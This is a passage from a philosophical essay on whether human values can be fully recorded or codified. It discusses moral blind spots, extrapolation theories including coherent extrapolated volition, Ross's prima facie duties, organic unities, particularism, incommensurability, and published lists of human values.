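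His other argument needs no history. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure of each of 15 independent propositions, for example that present rates of imprisonment are not a catastrophe, and that present levels of aid to the poor are not one either. Her confidence that all 15 are true should then be

$$0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$$

Williams thinks a real list would be longer and that some of the errors on it are much more likely than 5 per cent. Caution doesn't help much either, because a society can err in opposite directions. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States tolerates about a million murders a year. If consciousness is what matters, and pigs have even a hundredth as much of it as humans, killing a hundred million pigs a year is comparably bad. If neither fetuses nor pigs matter, about a million women a year disrupt their lives by carrying accidental pregnancies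 to term because their culture has taught them a falsehood.

The figure of 46 per cent depends on how the errors are related. Williams notes that some of them exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently, which lowers the chance of having made none. If no two of the 15 errors could occur together, that chance would be $1 - 15 \times 0.05$, or 25 per cent. But errors with a common cause tend to occur together, and if either all 15 occurred or none did, the chance would be 95 per cent. The arithmetic alone therefore allows anything between 25 and 95 per cent. For example, none of the 15 would be errors if there were no objective moral facts to get wrong. Williams sets this possibility aside because he is writing mainly for other moral realists.

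Many of the errors he describes could also occur even if an inventory of values omitted nothing. A society might care about children but be mistaken about what harms them, as it would be if Richard Dawkins is right that religious indoctrination can amount to child abuse. It might value keeping promises but give this too little weight. More than 800,000 American couples a year divorce after vowing to stay together until death, and Williams asks what would follow if fidelity mattered as much as not harming people. An inventory could list both "children's welfare" and "fidelity", and a society with exactly those values could still go badly wrong. So the chance that an inventory omits something important is lower than the chance of a catastrophe. Omissions are clearest where a society is wrong about who counts morally, or where nobody has yet raised the issue.

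The argument from history also assumes that moral change has mostly been improvement. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about whether people in the future will come to agree on ethics, argues that people today got their values from that history, so they naturally see it as progress. If Germany had won the Second World War, its heirs might now see a different series of changes as improvements. By some standards there has also been regress, such as the rise of factory farming, which did not exist in 1900.

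Even someone who rejects moral realism can accept a weaker form of the induction, that people in 2200 will probably condemn something that seems harmless now. This prediction gives no reason to think those people will be right, but if it is correct, a record of present values will go out of date.

### What would a record of a slave-holding society have contained?

Slavery is the usual example of a moral blind spot. The 1860 United States census counted about 31 million people, nearly 4 million of them slaves. A record of everyone's values that year would have included those of the slaves, who had strong reasons to value freedom, as well as the writings of the abolitionists. It would have missed the slaves' values only if it had been limited to citizens, voters, or people who published books.

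But wanting to be free oneself is different from believing that nobody should be a slave. In ancient Rome, many freed slaves went on to own slaves. A snapshot of first-century Rome would contain many wishes to escape slavery but very few objections to the institution itself. Slavery did have some critics in the ancient world. Aristotle mentions people who considered it unjust because it rested on force, though he disagreed with them. About seven centuries later, the bishop Gregory of Nyssa condemned owning human beings outright.

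Critics often appealed to values that they claimed their opponents already held. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote one of the earliest known protests against slavery in the English colonies. They appealed to the rule that people should treat others as they would wish to be treated, which Christian slave-owners also professed. If the settlers were right, the colonists could have concluded that slavery was wrong by applying this rule to people they had excluded from it. A record of the colonists' values would have included the rule but defined its scope too narrowly.

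The Germantown protest is easy to pick out now, but in 1688 it was one of many minority convictions, alongside others about dancing, usury and the proper day for the Sabbath. Nothing in a snapshot would have marked it as the one later generations would share. To include it, a compiler would have had to accept every conviction held by four people, and many of those would have been errors. Critics of slavery also often saw only part of what came later. Yudkowsky (2004) writes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that even most abolitionists in America in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

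### Values that come with experience

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach someone what she could not have learned in any other way and also change what she cares about. Paul's best-known example is having a child. A childless woman can read about parenthood and question parents, but on Paul's account she can't know what it would be like for her. If she has a child, she will judge the result by a parent's preferences, which she doesn't have yet. So she can't choose in the usual way, by estimating how much she would value each outcome.

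This is a serious gap in a record of that one woman's values, but a smaller one in a record of humanity, because the snapshot includes billions of parents. It would still miss values that depend on experiences no living person has had. Before 1961 nobody had seen the Earth from space, and some of the astronauts who have seen it since describe a new attachment to the planet as a whole. A snapshot from 1960 would contain at most guesses about that feeling, although it would include the brains of people who would later have it.

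Some people are trying to acquire a value they don't yet have. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard considers a student who takes a music class because she wants to love music that does not yet move her. Her reason can't be the value she will later find in the music, since she hasn't found it yet. If she said she was there for the grade, she would be misdescribing what she was doing. Callard calls a reason like hers proleptic, meaning that the student treats it as a stand-in for a better reason she hopes to have later.

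A snapshot would show this student bored during the slow movement and vaguely convinced that she is missing something. Listing "good grades" as her value would describe her poorly, and listing "classical music" would credit her with a value she may never acquire. The smoker who wants to be rid of her craving can remember life before cigarettes, but the student can only describe what she wants indirectly. Perhaps the most accurate entry is her own description, something like "whatever other people hear in this".

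### Those who cannot speak for themselves

A snapshot of humanity includes infants, whose brains contain wishes for milk, warmth and familiar faces. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old's parents, but not the infant itself, have the idea that it should grow into a human adult. Extrapolating only the infant's own wishes might produce a very capable infant that had never become a person in the usual sense, which would horrify most parents. He thinks people with Alzheimer's disease raise a similar problem, because they may no longer wish to be rescued.

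A description of humanity includes animals only as things that people have attitudes about. A caged hen has an interest in turning round, whether or not she has values, but the description records only what people want for hens, and most people seldom think about them. According to Forethought, factory farms were killing over 70 billion land animals a year by 2025. Forethought also observes that much past progress against cruelty happened because the victims protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do any of this, and neither can people who don't exist yet. Forethought adds digital minds to the list, since designers could build them never to complain.

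Williams has a stranger example. The two halves of the human brain communicate through a bundle of fibres called the corpus callosum, which most people assume joins them into a single mind. Suppose it instead lets a dominant consciousness in one half give orders to a subordinate one in the other. America would then have 300 million slaves whom nobody had noticed, and interviews might miss them, because the dominant half might do the talking. Williams offers this only as a possibility that most readers will never have considered. A snapshot that included brains might contain evidence for it, but a compiler would have to think of looking for that evidence.

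### Asking a better-informed self

The usual proposal for recovering missing values is extrapolation. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains the everyday intuition behind it with two examples. He would stop wanting to drink from a glass if he learned it held poison, and stop wanting to see a man hanged if he learned the man was the defence attorney, not the accused. In each case the later desire seems better than the earlier one, and the extra information seems to be the reason.

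Philosophers have turned this thought into several procedures. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed one for deciding what is right. He starts with an ordinary human being and supposes that she knows all the non-moral facts and can imagine them vividly. He also supposes that she has no personal stake in the matter, has no attachments to particular people, and is consistent. In his view, an act is right if this ideal observer would approve of it.

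In 1986, Peter Railton proposed a way to determine what is good for a particular person. He imagined her with full information about herself and her circumstances and with her reasoning corrected, but otherwise unchanged, and asked what this improved version would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it and craves milk, which would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. What the informed Lonnie wants for himself could be the wrong guide, because he may not be thirsty. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith also asks what an improved self would advise. This advisor has all the relevant true beliefs and a coherent set of desires, and Smith expected all such advisors to converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances.

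Kurt Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, calls the improved self an "Ideal Advisor". The smoker's advisor would know how she would feel after a year without cigarettes, and would probably tell her to stop. The music student's advisor would know whether the student will ever come to love the slow movement.

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone should improve a person's attitudes before consulting them. Putting a fresh battery in a watch makes sense because the watch is meant to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. But if the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a fresh battery would make it no more accurate. Similarly, if a person's attitudes are what make things good for her, it is unclear why her actual attitudes need correcting.

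An example in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) suggests part of an answer. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. She wants a marriage she can't have. Correcting her information ensures that her attitudes are about the marriage she would actually get. This justifies giving her more facts, but it does less to justify making her more consistent or more impartial, since those steps change the attitudes themselves.

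### Can one advisor know every life?

An advisor has to compare the lives open to a person. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes someone choosing between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business. Whichever she chooses, she will become a different person, with different loves and hates. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues for similar reasons that the whole approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of his argument by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, distinguishes two ways an advisor might learn what each life is like from the inside.

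For example, a woman from an Amish farming community could stay or leave. Her advisor might live through the possible lives one after another, but would then arrive at the farm with memories of universities and cities. Part of what the farm is like for the Amish woman is that she has never known anything else, so the advisor would be judging a life she hadn't experienced. Alternatively, the advisor might lose her memory before each life and get all her memories back at the end. She would then experience the farm as the Amish woman does. But she would have thought city life empty while on the farm and the farm stifling while in the city, and she would have to weigh these verdicts from some outlook. It isn't clear why that outlook should have authority for the Amish woman. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel adds that the limitations these theories remove play a fundamental role in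 shaping how people value things.

Rosati also asks why a person should accept such an advisor's authority. According to Beaulieu's summary in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, the objection is that full-information theories identify a person with her present motivations, which may conflict with her ideals about what sort of person to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals can be among her motivations. This reply works for the smoker, because her wish to be free of the craving is as much a fact about her as the craving is. It helps the Amish woman less if her ideals conflict with each other.

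Other defenders reply that an advisor doesn't have to be perfect. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Sobel's argument needs the premise that the advisor never errs, and a similar demand would rule out almost every moral theory. Stephen Campbell, one of the philosophers it discusses, thinks a ranking of lives can be accurate without being precise, and compares it to ranking flavours of ice cream. Another, Anton Tupa, thinks an advisor could judge a life from facts about it without taking up its point of view. A commenter suggested that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives are incomparable.

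This seems right about the Amish woman, and it fits the earlier point that an accurate description of someone's values may leave some trade-offs unsettled. But it limits what an advisor can contribute. She can report that both lives contain things worth having, which helps fill an inventory, but not how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal applies extrapolation to everyone at once. He was looking for a goal to give a very powerful AI system that would not fix the morality of 2004 in place for ever. He wanted the extrapolation to reach the moment when people realise, as they did about slavery, that some normal practice of theirs is a crime. His candidates for such a practice include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. The starting material could be a complete readout of each person's brain, which would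 be a large part of a snapshot. The procedure then goes roughly as follows:

1. Add knowledge. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense he wants box B.
2. Add thinking time and ability. A man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way if he thought for another week, and would prefer it.
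3. Make people more like the people they wish they were. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. His extrapolated wishes do not include the murder.
4. Let people grow up together, because they change one another's minds.
5. Look for agreement. Strength matters as well as numbers, so the firm and clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent.

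Yudkowsky also wants to track three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. Spread is unpredictability: someone might come to want any of several things. Muddle is self-contradiction, such as wanting a banana only while one doesn't have it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. As distance and spread grow, the result should quickly lose its power to make things happen, and more slowly lose its power to prevent them. If people's remote future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could understand, that is a poor reason to fill the world with cheesecake, but a decent reason not to destroy the cheesecake that already exists.

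Humanity's extrapolated wishes may also turn out to be incoherent. Yudkowsky insists that the system should then stop rather than force an answer. Even a successful result would only be a starting point, since the extrapolated people could replace the procedure with another.

### The order of reflection

The steps can give different results in a different order. Suppose a devout woman wishes she were more obedient to her church. If the procedure first makes her more like the person she wishes to be, she becomes more obedient. When it then gives her the history of the church, she accepts the bishops' interpretation of it and remains devout. If it gives her the history first, she may be shocked by it and lose the wish to obey, and the next step then makes her more independent. Writing $m$ for her present mind, $K$ for adding knowledge and $W$ for making her more as she wishes to be,

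$$W(K(m)) \neq K(W(m))$$

Both versions of her result from the same snapshot and the same two improvements, and each would probably be glad she wasn't the other.

Yudkowsky recognises the problem and rules out circular instructions, such as asking what standard of wisdom people would choose if they were wiser by that same standard. He allows asking what standard they would choose if they knew more, and then starting the extrapolation again from those better-informed people. He would also let the programmers try the steps in a different order if the first order produced no agreement. He would allow them about three attempts at the whole procedure, and calculates that choosing among three outcomes gives them $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of influence over the future.

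He accepts that different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, and he doesn't mind which one people reach as long as it is a good place to live. His later post *What I Think, If Not Why* describes overlaying the possible reflective equilibria of the whole species and looking for what has most support among them. A reflective equilibrium is a state in which someone's principles no longer conflict with her judgments about particular cases. This may be a sensible way to choose a future, but someone recording what the devout woman values would need a separate entry for each endpoint, and the overlap between them may be small.

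### Would everyone reach the same place?

Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes, which more knowledge would correct. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, because enemies want opposite things for each other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up.

Forethought is more doubtful. People with very different outlooks already agree about health, wealth and autonomy, but these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so this agreement is weak evidence of what each person ultimately wants. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support curing diseases. With far more power to shape lives, the first might aim for uninterrupted bliss, in which people have few preferences left to satisfy. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy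 until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to two walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres the walkers are still close together, whatever directions they took, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction will have left them far apart.

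Forethought's main argument covers both moral realism and anti-realism. If there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, careful thinkers may well come to believe them. But those truths might seem alien, and people might then refuse to act on them or avoid learning them. If there are no such truths, each person has to reflect in whatever way she endorses. She must decide how much weight to give her first intuitions when they conflict with a tidy theory, which arguments persuade her, and how far she is willing to move from where she began. Forethought calls these open choices "free parameters" and sees no reason why different people should make them the same way. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best.

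The image of the walkers may be too pessimistic, because they wander at random, while reflection responds to reasons. Forethought also sets a demanding standard. It asks whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a future that is nearly as good as possible, and it assumes that only a narrow range of futures qualifies. A list of values requires less agreement. People whose reflection led them to many different theories might all conclude that the suffering of chickens matters, and it would then belong on the list even if they never agreed on its weight. Forethought's argument is therefore a stronger objection to a formula with exact weights than to a list.

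### When the starting point lacks the seed

Yudkowsky describes extrapolation as climbing a mountain from the foothills of one's present self. What it can recover depends on what people already care about. If they care about suffering wherever it occurs and merely doubt that fish can feel, learning the facts will change their minds about the fish suffocating on the deck of a boat, and extrapolation will recover the missing concern. If they care only about human suffering but dislike making distinctions they cannot defend, argument might persuade them. This is roughly what the Germantown settlers hoped to do with the golden rule. But people who feel nothing for other species and don't mind being inconsistent could learn everything about the nerves of fish and remain indifferent. Extrapolating their values would correctly show that fish don't matter to them. A realist would say that the procedure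 had missed something, but nothing in the procedure would reveal this.

A value can develop from a disposition that is neither a belief nor a desire. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have a palate that would love it, and the astronauts in 1960 already had brains capable of the attachment they later felt. A good enough simulation might recover both from a snapshot. But its predictions about experiences that nobody had yet had would be guesses, and they would get worse as the experiences became less familiar.

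But if a seed is anything that some course of experience could turn into a value, people have the seeds of nearly every value. Years of indoctrination, for example, can make ordinary people cruel. An extrapolator has to decide which changes count as learning or maturing and which count as damage, and the snapshot does not settle this normative question either. She also has to decide how far to extrapolate. Stopping early would leave the Americans of 1800 still recoiling from interracial marriage, but continuing for long enough may produce values that the people she started with would not recognise as theirs. Forethought suspects that many people would find their fully reflective selves alien and unappealing.

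The outcome also depends on how many people have the seed. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20 per cent of humanity would care about fairness after reflection. The rest might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by it. The victims would have no vote, because they would not exist yet. He calls this a real possibility, but refuses to prevent it by writing a list of rights into the procedure, because he expects that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong.

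His safeguard is a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who could look at the outcome in advance and answer only yes or no. The judge would have to be someone alive now, and would share our blind spots. Such a judge, chosen in 1800 and shown the America of 2000, might well have said no.

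## Can human values be written down as a list or a formula?

Even if a compiler could fill these gaps and learn everything that people value, she would still have to write it down, and several philosophers doubt that she could.

In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) listed several duties: keeping promises and telling the truth, making up for wrongs one has done, returning favours, seeing that people get the happiness they deserve, doing good to others, improving oneself, and not injuring anyone. He offered the list "without claiming completeness or finality". According to Michigan Tech's *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, he answered the complaint that the list was unsystematic by saying he claimed only that it was accurate as far as it went.

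Ross called these *prima facie* duties. Each one always counts in favour of an act, but another may count for more. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise if he can help the victims of an accident instead. To decide, he has to study the situation until he forms a "considered opinion (it is never more)". Ross thought people could be certain that promises matter but never certain what to do in a particular case, because no principle leads from the separate duties to a verdict. He compared this to judging a poem, since nobody deduces how beautiful a poem is overall from its particular beauties and defects.

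In one of Ross's examples, keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B. Ross thinks one should keep the promise unless the difference is much greater. Someone compiling human values could try to measure the promise's weight by raising B's share until Ross changed his mind, but a more trivial promise would have a different weight. Ross says that no principle generates such figures. He offers the comparison with a poem but doesn't prove the claim.

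Promises are also a problem for any formula that scores states of the world. If the score rises with the number of promises kept, breaking a promise will score higher than keeping it whenever that leads two strangers to keep theirs. Ross complained that theories of this kind ignore the "highly personal character of duty", since a promise creates a duty to one particular person. The formula could count only the promises of whoever is acting, but then each person would need a different formula.

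### Wholes and their parts

As Heathwood explains in *Organic Unities* (2013), G. E. Moore warned in 1903 against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called a whole whose value differs from that sum an organic unity. For example, two lives could contain the same good and bad days, ordered so that one life gets steadily better and the other steadily worse. Many people would choose the one that gets better, even though the simplest way to judge a life, adding up how well each day went, would rate the two equally.

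The difference can be large enough to turn two goods into something bad. Suppose a man's brother is dying. Other things being equal, it is good for the man to be cheerful and good for him to know the truth about his brother. If cheerfulness scores 3 and knowledge scores 2, the total is 5 when he knows his brother is dying and is cheerful anyway. That score seems badly wrong. Many people would think the combination worse than having neither good, and might score it at −4. Pleasure and knowledge are both on Frankena's list, so a compiler who copied it would have named both goods but missed what is wrong with combining them here.

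A formula can include the combination:

$$V = 3p + 2k - 9pk$$

Here $p$ is 1 if he is in high spirits and 0 if he isn't, and $k$ is defined the same way for knowledge. The last term applies only when he has both. A full formula might need many such terms. If each of Frankena's eighteen lines is either present or absent, there are 153 pairs and 262,125 combinations of two or more. Most probably need no term, but someone has to find out which ones do.

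One might reply that the values do add up and that the list was just missing an entry for callousness, at −9. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle itself, so there may be no organic unities in his sense. But someone compiling the list needs the −9 whichever side is right, and she wouldn't find it by studying pleasure and knowledge separately.

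Even the corrected formula fails if the dying brother has begged the man to keep laughing. Being cheerful at the bedside is then a kindness, and the −9 should not apply. A compiler could add a term for this too, but she might never finish adding terms.

### The case against codes

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that a person who tried to write down her moral views as a code would not succeed. However subtle the code, he thinks, she will meet cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong to her. This can happen without her changing her mind, because no universal formula could capture her view.

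McDowell's main example is kindness. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact about an act is that someone has a right to it, even if it will upset someone else. She has to recognize these cases, so she can't be fully kind without being fair. McDowell extends the argument to all the virtues and concludes that they are aspects of a single ability to see what a situation requires. On this view, a list with separate entries for kindness and fairness would divide an ability that works only as a whole.

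McDowell also doubts that good people weigh reasons as a formula would. When courage requires someone to face danger, an ordinary formula would count the danger as a reason to run away, outweighed by a stronger reason to stay. Following Aristotle, McDowell thinks a courageous person sees no reason to run away at that moment, although she cares about staying alive. To describe her, a formula would have to give safety a high weight on most days but reduce it to zero when courage requires her to face danger.

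McDowell argues that a person can apply her values consistently without a formula, using an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6, 8. After 1,000 he writes 1,004 and 1,008, and he insists that he is doing the same thing as before. His earlier answers don't rule this out. Nor does his having said "I'm adding 2 each time", since he may have understood those words differently all along. On McDowell's account, people continue the series in the same way because they share a sense of what is similar to what. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, moral judgment can depend on it without being inconsistent.

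This removes one reason for thinking that a moral code must exist, but it doesn't show that there is none. The same argument applies to "add 2", which is still a good code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that an argument from rule-following seems to apply wherever people use concepts, so it doesn't show anything distinctive about morality. The rest of McDowell's case is his claim that no reasonably adult moral outlook looks codifiable to "an unprejudiced eye". The history of ethics probably supports him, although philosophers have only tried codes short enough for a person to read.

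Jonathan Dancy disagrees with Ross, who held that keeping a promise always counts in an act's favour, even when other duties outweigh it. Dancy holds that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the humour of a remark is usually a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, its humour may be no reason at all, and at some moments it may be a reason to keep quiet. If the mood is needlessly sombre, the humour counts for more than usual. Both the size and the sign of humour's weight in the formula would therefore depend on everything else in the situation.

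As a particularist, Dancy denies that morality depends on principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version of this view is that some moral principles may exist but are "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need.

Opponents reply that one can write the exceptions into the principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of replacing "killing is wrong" with "killing is wrong except in self-defence". A similar but longer entry for humour could cover offence, the audience and the mood. If the conditions are finite in number and behave regularly, Dancy's examples are compatible with a code. He answers that any principles that survived this way would be "cosmic accidents". An accidental formula that gave the right answer in every recorded case would still describe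 those cases accurately, but a compiler would have no reason to trust it in a new one.

Selim Berker has a different objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also reports. Particularists say that humour sometimes "counts in favour" of a remark, but deny that any finite rule takes us from all the reasons in a situation to a verdict. Berker argues that without such a rule, it is unclear what "counting in favour" means. If he is right, particularists need a finite rule for combining reasons, which would commit them to many principles without exceptions.

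### Patterns that people can learn but not write down

A child learns the words "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples, then applies them to new cases. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think this is a problem for particularists, who deny that right acts share any pattern describable without moral words. They conclude that there must be such a pattern, because otherwise the child would have nothing to learn from the examples.

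In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) describe how people's moral judgments change when the description of an act changes. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and decide that she was right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our original opinion. They also argue that moral words apply to things because of how those things are, so the things a moral word applies to must have something in common. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) responds to this argument by defending a limited form of the view that they need not.

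The difficulty of stating the pattern may have little to do with morality. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* argues that more general factors can explain why no description in other terms seems to capture everything an evaluative word covers. Similarly, it is hard to say what all chairs have in common using only words for shapes and materials.

McDowell had already considered how pupils learn from so few examples. He thought that guessing a complete universal formula from them would be at least as hard to explain as simply learning to handle new cases correctly. In his view, teaching changes which similarities pupils notice. This is plausible, but there could still be a pattern. Most people can recognise an old friend after twenty years, even from the side and in a hat, but none of them could write instructions that would let a stranger do it. They are still responding to something in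 the friend's face, and a finite brain can detect it.

So a pattern may be learnable, and even fit into a finite text, without fitting into a list that anyone could read. If a person's judgments depend on her brain, someone with a full enough description of her brain and enough computing power could predict her verdict on any case she could understand. The description would have no entry for kindness, and whoever compiled it would still need a normative assumption to decide which of the predicted verdicts express her values. McDowell allows that a physical mechanism could give us good grounds for predicting what someone will do. But predicting that the pupil will write 1,002 does not by itself give us a reason to think that 1,002 is correct.

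The argument from learning is also weaker for unfamiliar cases. Some opponents of particularism claim that a wise person can judge reliably in every new situation, which would require a complete set of principles without exceptions. Critics reply that nobody is that wise, and that moral skill may fail when circumstances are completely new. Two pupils could agree about every case they had discussed and then disagree about the next one, as Wittgenstein's pupil and teacher disagree about how to continue a number series after 1,000.

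### Options that no single score can rank

A formula that gives each option a single score must rank any two options or treat them as equal. Many philosophers think some values are incommensurable, which literally means that they lack a common measure, though Ruth Chang (2013) notes in *Incommensurability (and incomparability)* that the word covers a jumble of loosely related ideas. The most important of these for a formula is that one option may be neither better than another, nor worse, nor exactly as good, as may be the case when choosing between political freedom and material security.

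Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, discusses a choice between a career in corporate law and one in philosophy. Fill in the details so that neither seems better as a career. Now add $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. The improved legal career is better than the original one, but it doesn't seem to follow that it is better than philosophy. If so, the two original careers were not equally good, because any improvement to one of two equally good things makes it better than the other. Write $L$ for the original legal career, $L^+$ for the improved one and $P$ for philosophy. A formula that ranks neither original career above the other must give them the same score, and then

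$$U(L^+) > U(L) = U(P)$$

The formula therefore ranks the improved legal career above philosophy, a ranking that seemed unjustified. No formula of this kind can describe someone who thinks about the careers this way.

Perhaps one of the careers is better and we just can't tell which. Chang replies with a case where this is hard to believe. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. You know everything relevant about how they taste to you, so it is unclear what you could be ignorant of. Nobody knows that much about careers, though, so ignorance is harder to rule out there.

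Philosophers who accept the argument usually conclude that the two careers cannot be compared. Chang disagrees, and proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par". She considers whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi, so he can be compared with him. Small improvements in one respect at a time lead back to Michelangelo, and Chang thinks no such improvement could make a sculptor who was comparable with Mozart incomparable with him. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared, even if neither was more creative and they were not equally creative.

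This resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Chang recognises the danger and argues that her cases don't depend on vague words. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable with" is itself vague, and that her defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument. *Parity and Comparability* also focuses on this step. The $1,000 example is more secure than the sculptors example, and it is enough to raise a problem for a single score.

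A compiler could respond by recording a range of weights and ranking one option above another only when it scores higher on every weighting in the range. Suppose a career in law scores 8 for pay and 4 for interest, and a career in philosophy scores 4 and 8. If the weight on pay can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on interest, philosophy wins by 6.4 to 5.6 at one end of the range and law wins by the same margin at the other, so the compiler leaves them unranked. Raising law's pay score from 8 to 8.1 improves its total on every weighting but still leaves the two unranked. Law ranks above philosophy only if its pay score rises above 10.

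This describes people better than a single score does, though few people's attitudes change as sharply as the scores do at 10. It also leaves law and philosophy unranked relative to each other and doesn't show whether they are on a par or incomparable. Chang thinks the difference matters because, in her view, one can justify a choice between two options only if they are comparable. Recording that difference would require a separate mark for parity.

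### Which kind of completeness is at risk?

Most of these arguments don't rule out the least ambitious aim, which is to name every value. Ross didn't claim that his list was complete, but he gave no reason to think it couldn't be completed. Organic unities are a more serious problem for this aim, because people can notice some entries, such as callousness, only by considering combinations of things. Dancy's examples would change what an entry means. "Humour" would be something that can matter, for better or worse, rather than something that always improves a remark.

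Ross, McDowell and Chang all give reasons to doubt that a formula could settle every trade-off. Ross found no rule for weighing duties, and McDowell thinks that in some situations a good person doesn't weigh the danger at all. But if the two careers in the small-improvement argument are on a par or incomparable, a description doesn't miss a ranking of them, because there is none, as with freedom and security. If one career is better and nobody can tell which, the description does leave out a ranking, but this is an omission only if the description is meant to record what is in fact worth choosing.

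McDowell's and Dancy's arguments are strongest against the hope of settling every unfamiliar case. Jackson, Pettit and Smith give a good reason to expect a pattern in the cases people already agree about, and descriptions of people's brains might contain that pattern. But people who agree about those cases might still disagree about the pill that would leave the smoker at peace with her craving, even if they all understood the examples they learned from.

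## How complete are the inventories of values drawn up so far?

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to list the main human values. Some of their inventories have fewer than ten entries, and one has 158. Nobody has a complete inventory to compare them with, but authors and critics have revised several, and the revisions show what the first versions left out.

### Lists that philosophers made by reflection

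In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), the legal philosopher John Finnis looked for the goods that people pursue for their own sake. He found seven: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. He thought every other worthwhile aim was a way of pursuing one or more of these, and he attached no importance to the number seven. In *Choosing Dimensions* (2008), the development economist Sabina Alkire gives a version that also has seven entries but divides them differently. It includes aesthetic experience under knowledge, groups work with play, and gives inner peace and self-direction separate entries. Finnis later added marriage to his own list. It is unclear whether this corrected an omission, because he could have counted marriage as a kind of friendship.

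The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten "central capabilities", things she thinks every government should make sure people are able to do or be. They are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material surroundings. Nussbaum gives the sociologist Erik Allardt much of the credit for recognising that animals and the natural environment matter, a value missing from Frankena's list. She describes her list as open to revision, but its wording barely changed between 2000 and 2011.

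Nussbaum argues that some freedoms are trivial and others harmful, so a theory that refuses to name the important ones gives too little guidance. Alkire reports that Amartya Sen did not object to listing capabilities, but did object to building "a grand mausoleum to one fixed and final list". He thought that to fix a list permanently would be to deny that people can make progress in understanding what matters. Critics of Nussbaum's list have asked who decides when someone disagrees with it. This seems a fair question, since a list can be open to revision and still have no procedure for revising it.

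One procedure is to keep asking the people concerned. Alkire describes village planning by SUNGI, a Pakistani organisation, in which men and women sometimes meet separately to choose their priorities, then negotiate a compromise if they differ. A village needs a single plan, but an inventory should include both sets of priorities, because the women still value whatever they gave up in the negotiation.

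Alkire (2002), in *Dimensions of Human Development*, compared many such lists, from fields including moral philosophy, cross-cultural psychology and poverty research. The lists of Frankena, Finnis and Nussbaum all include life, some form of knowledge or thought, and close relationships. They differ more on other candidates:

| Candidate | Frankena | Finnis (1980) | Nussbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Separate entry | No entry | Part of "senses, imagination and thought" |
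| Power | Separate entry | No entry | Only control over one's own surroundings |
| Religion | No separate entry, because it presupposes God | Separate entry | Freedom of worship, under "senses, imagination and thought" |
| Animals and nature | No entry | No entry | Separate entry |

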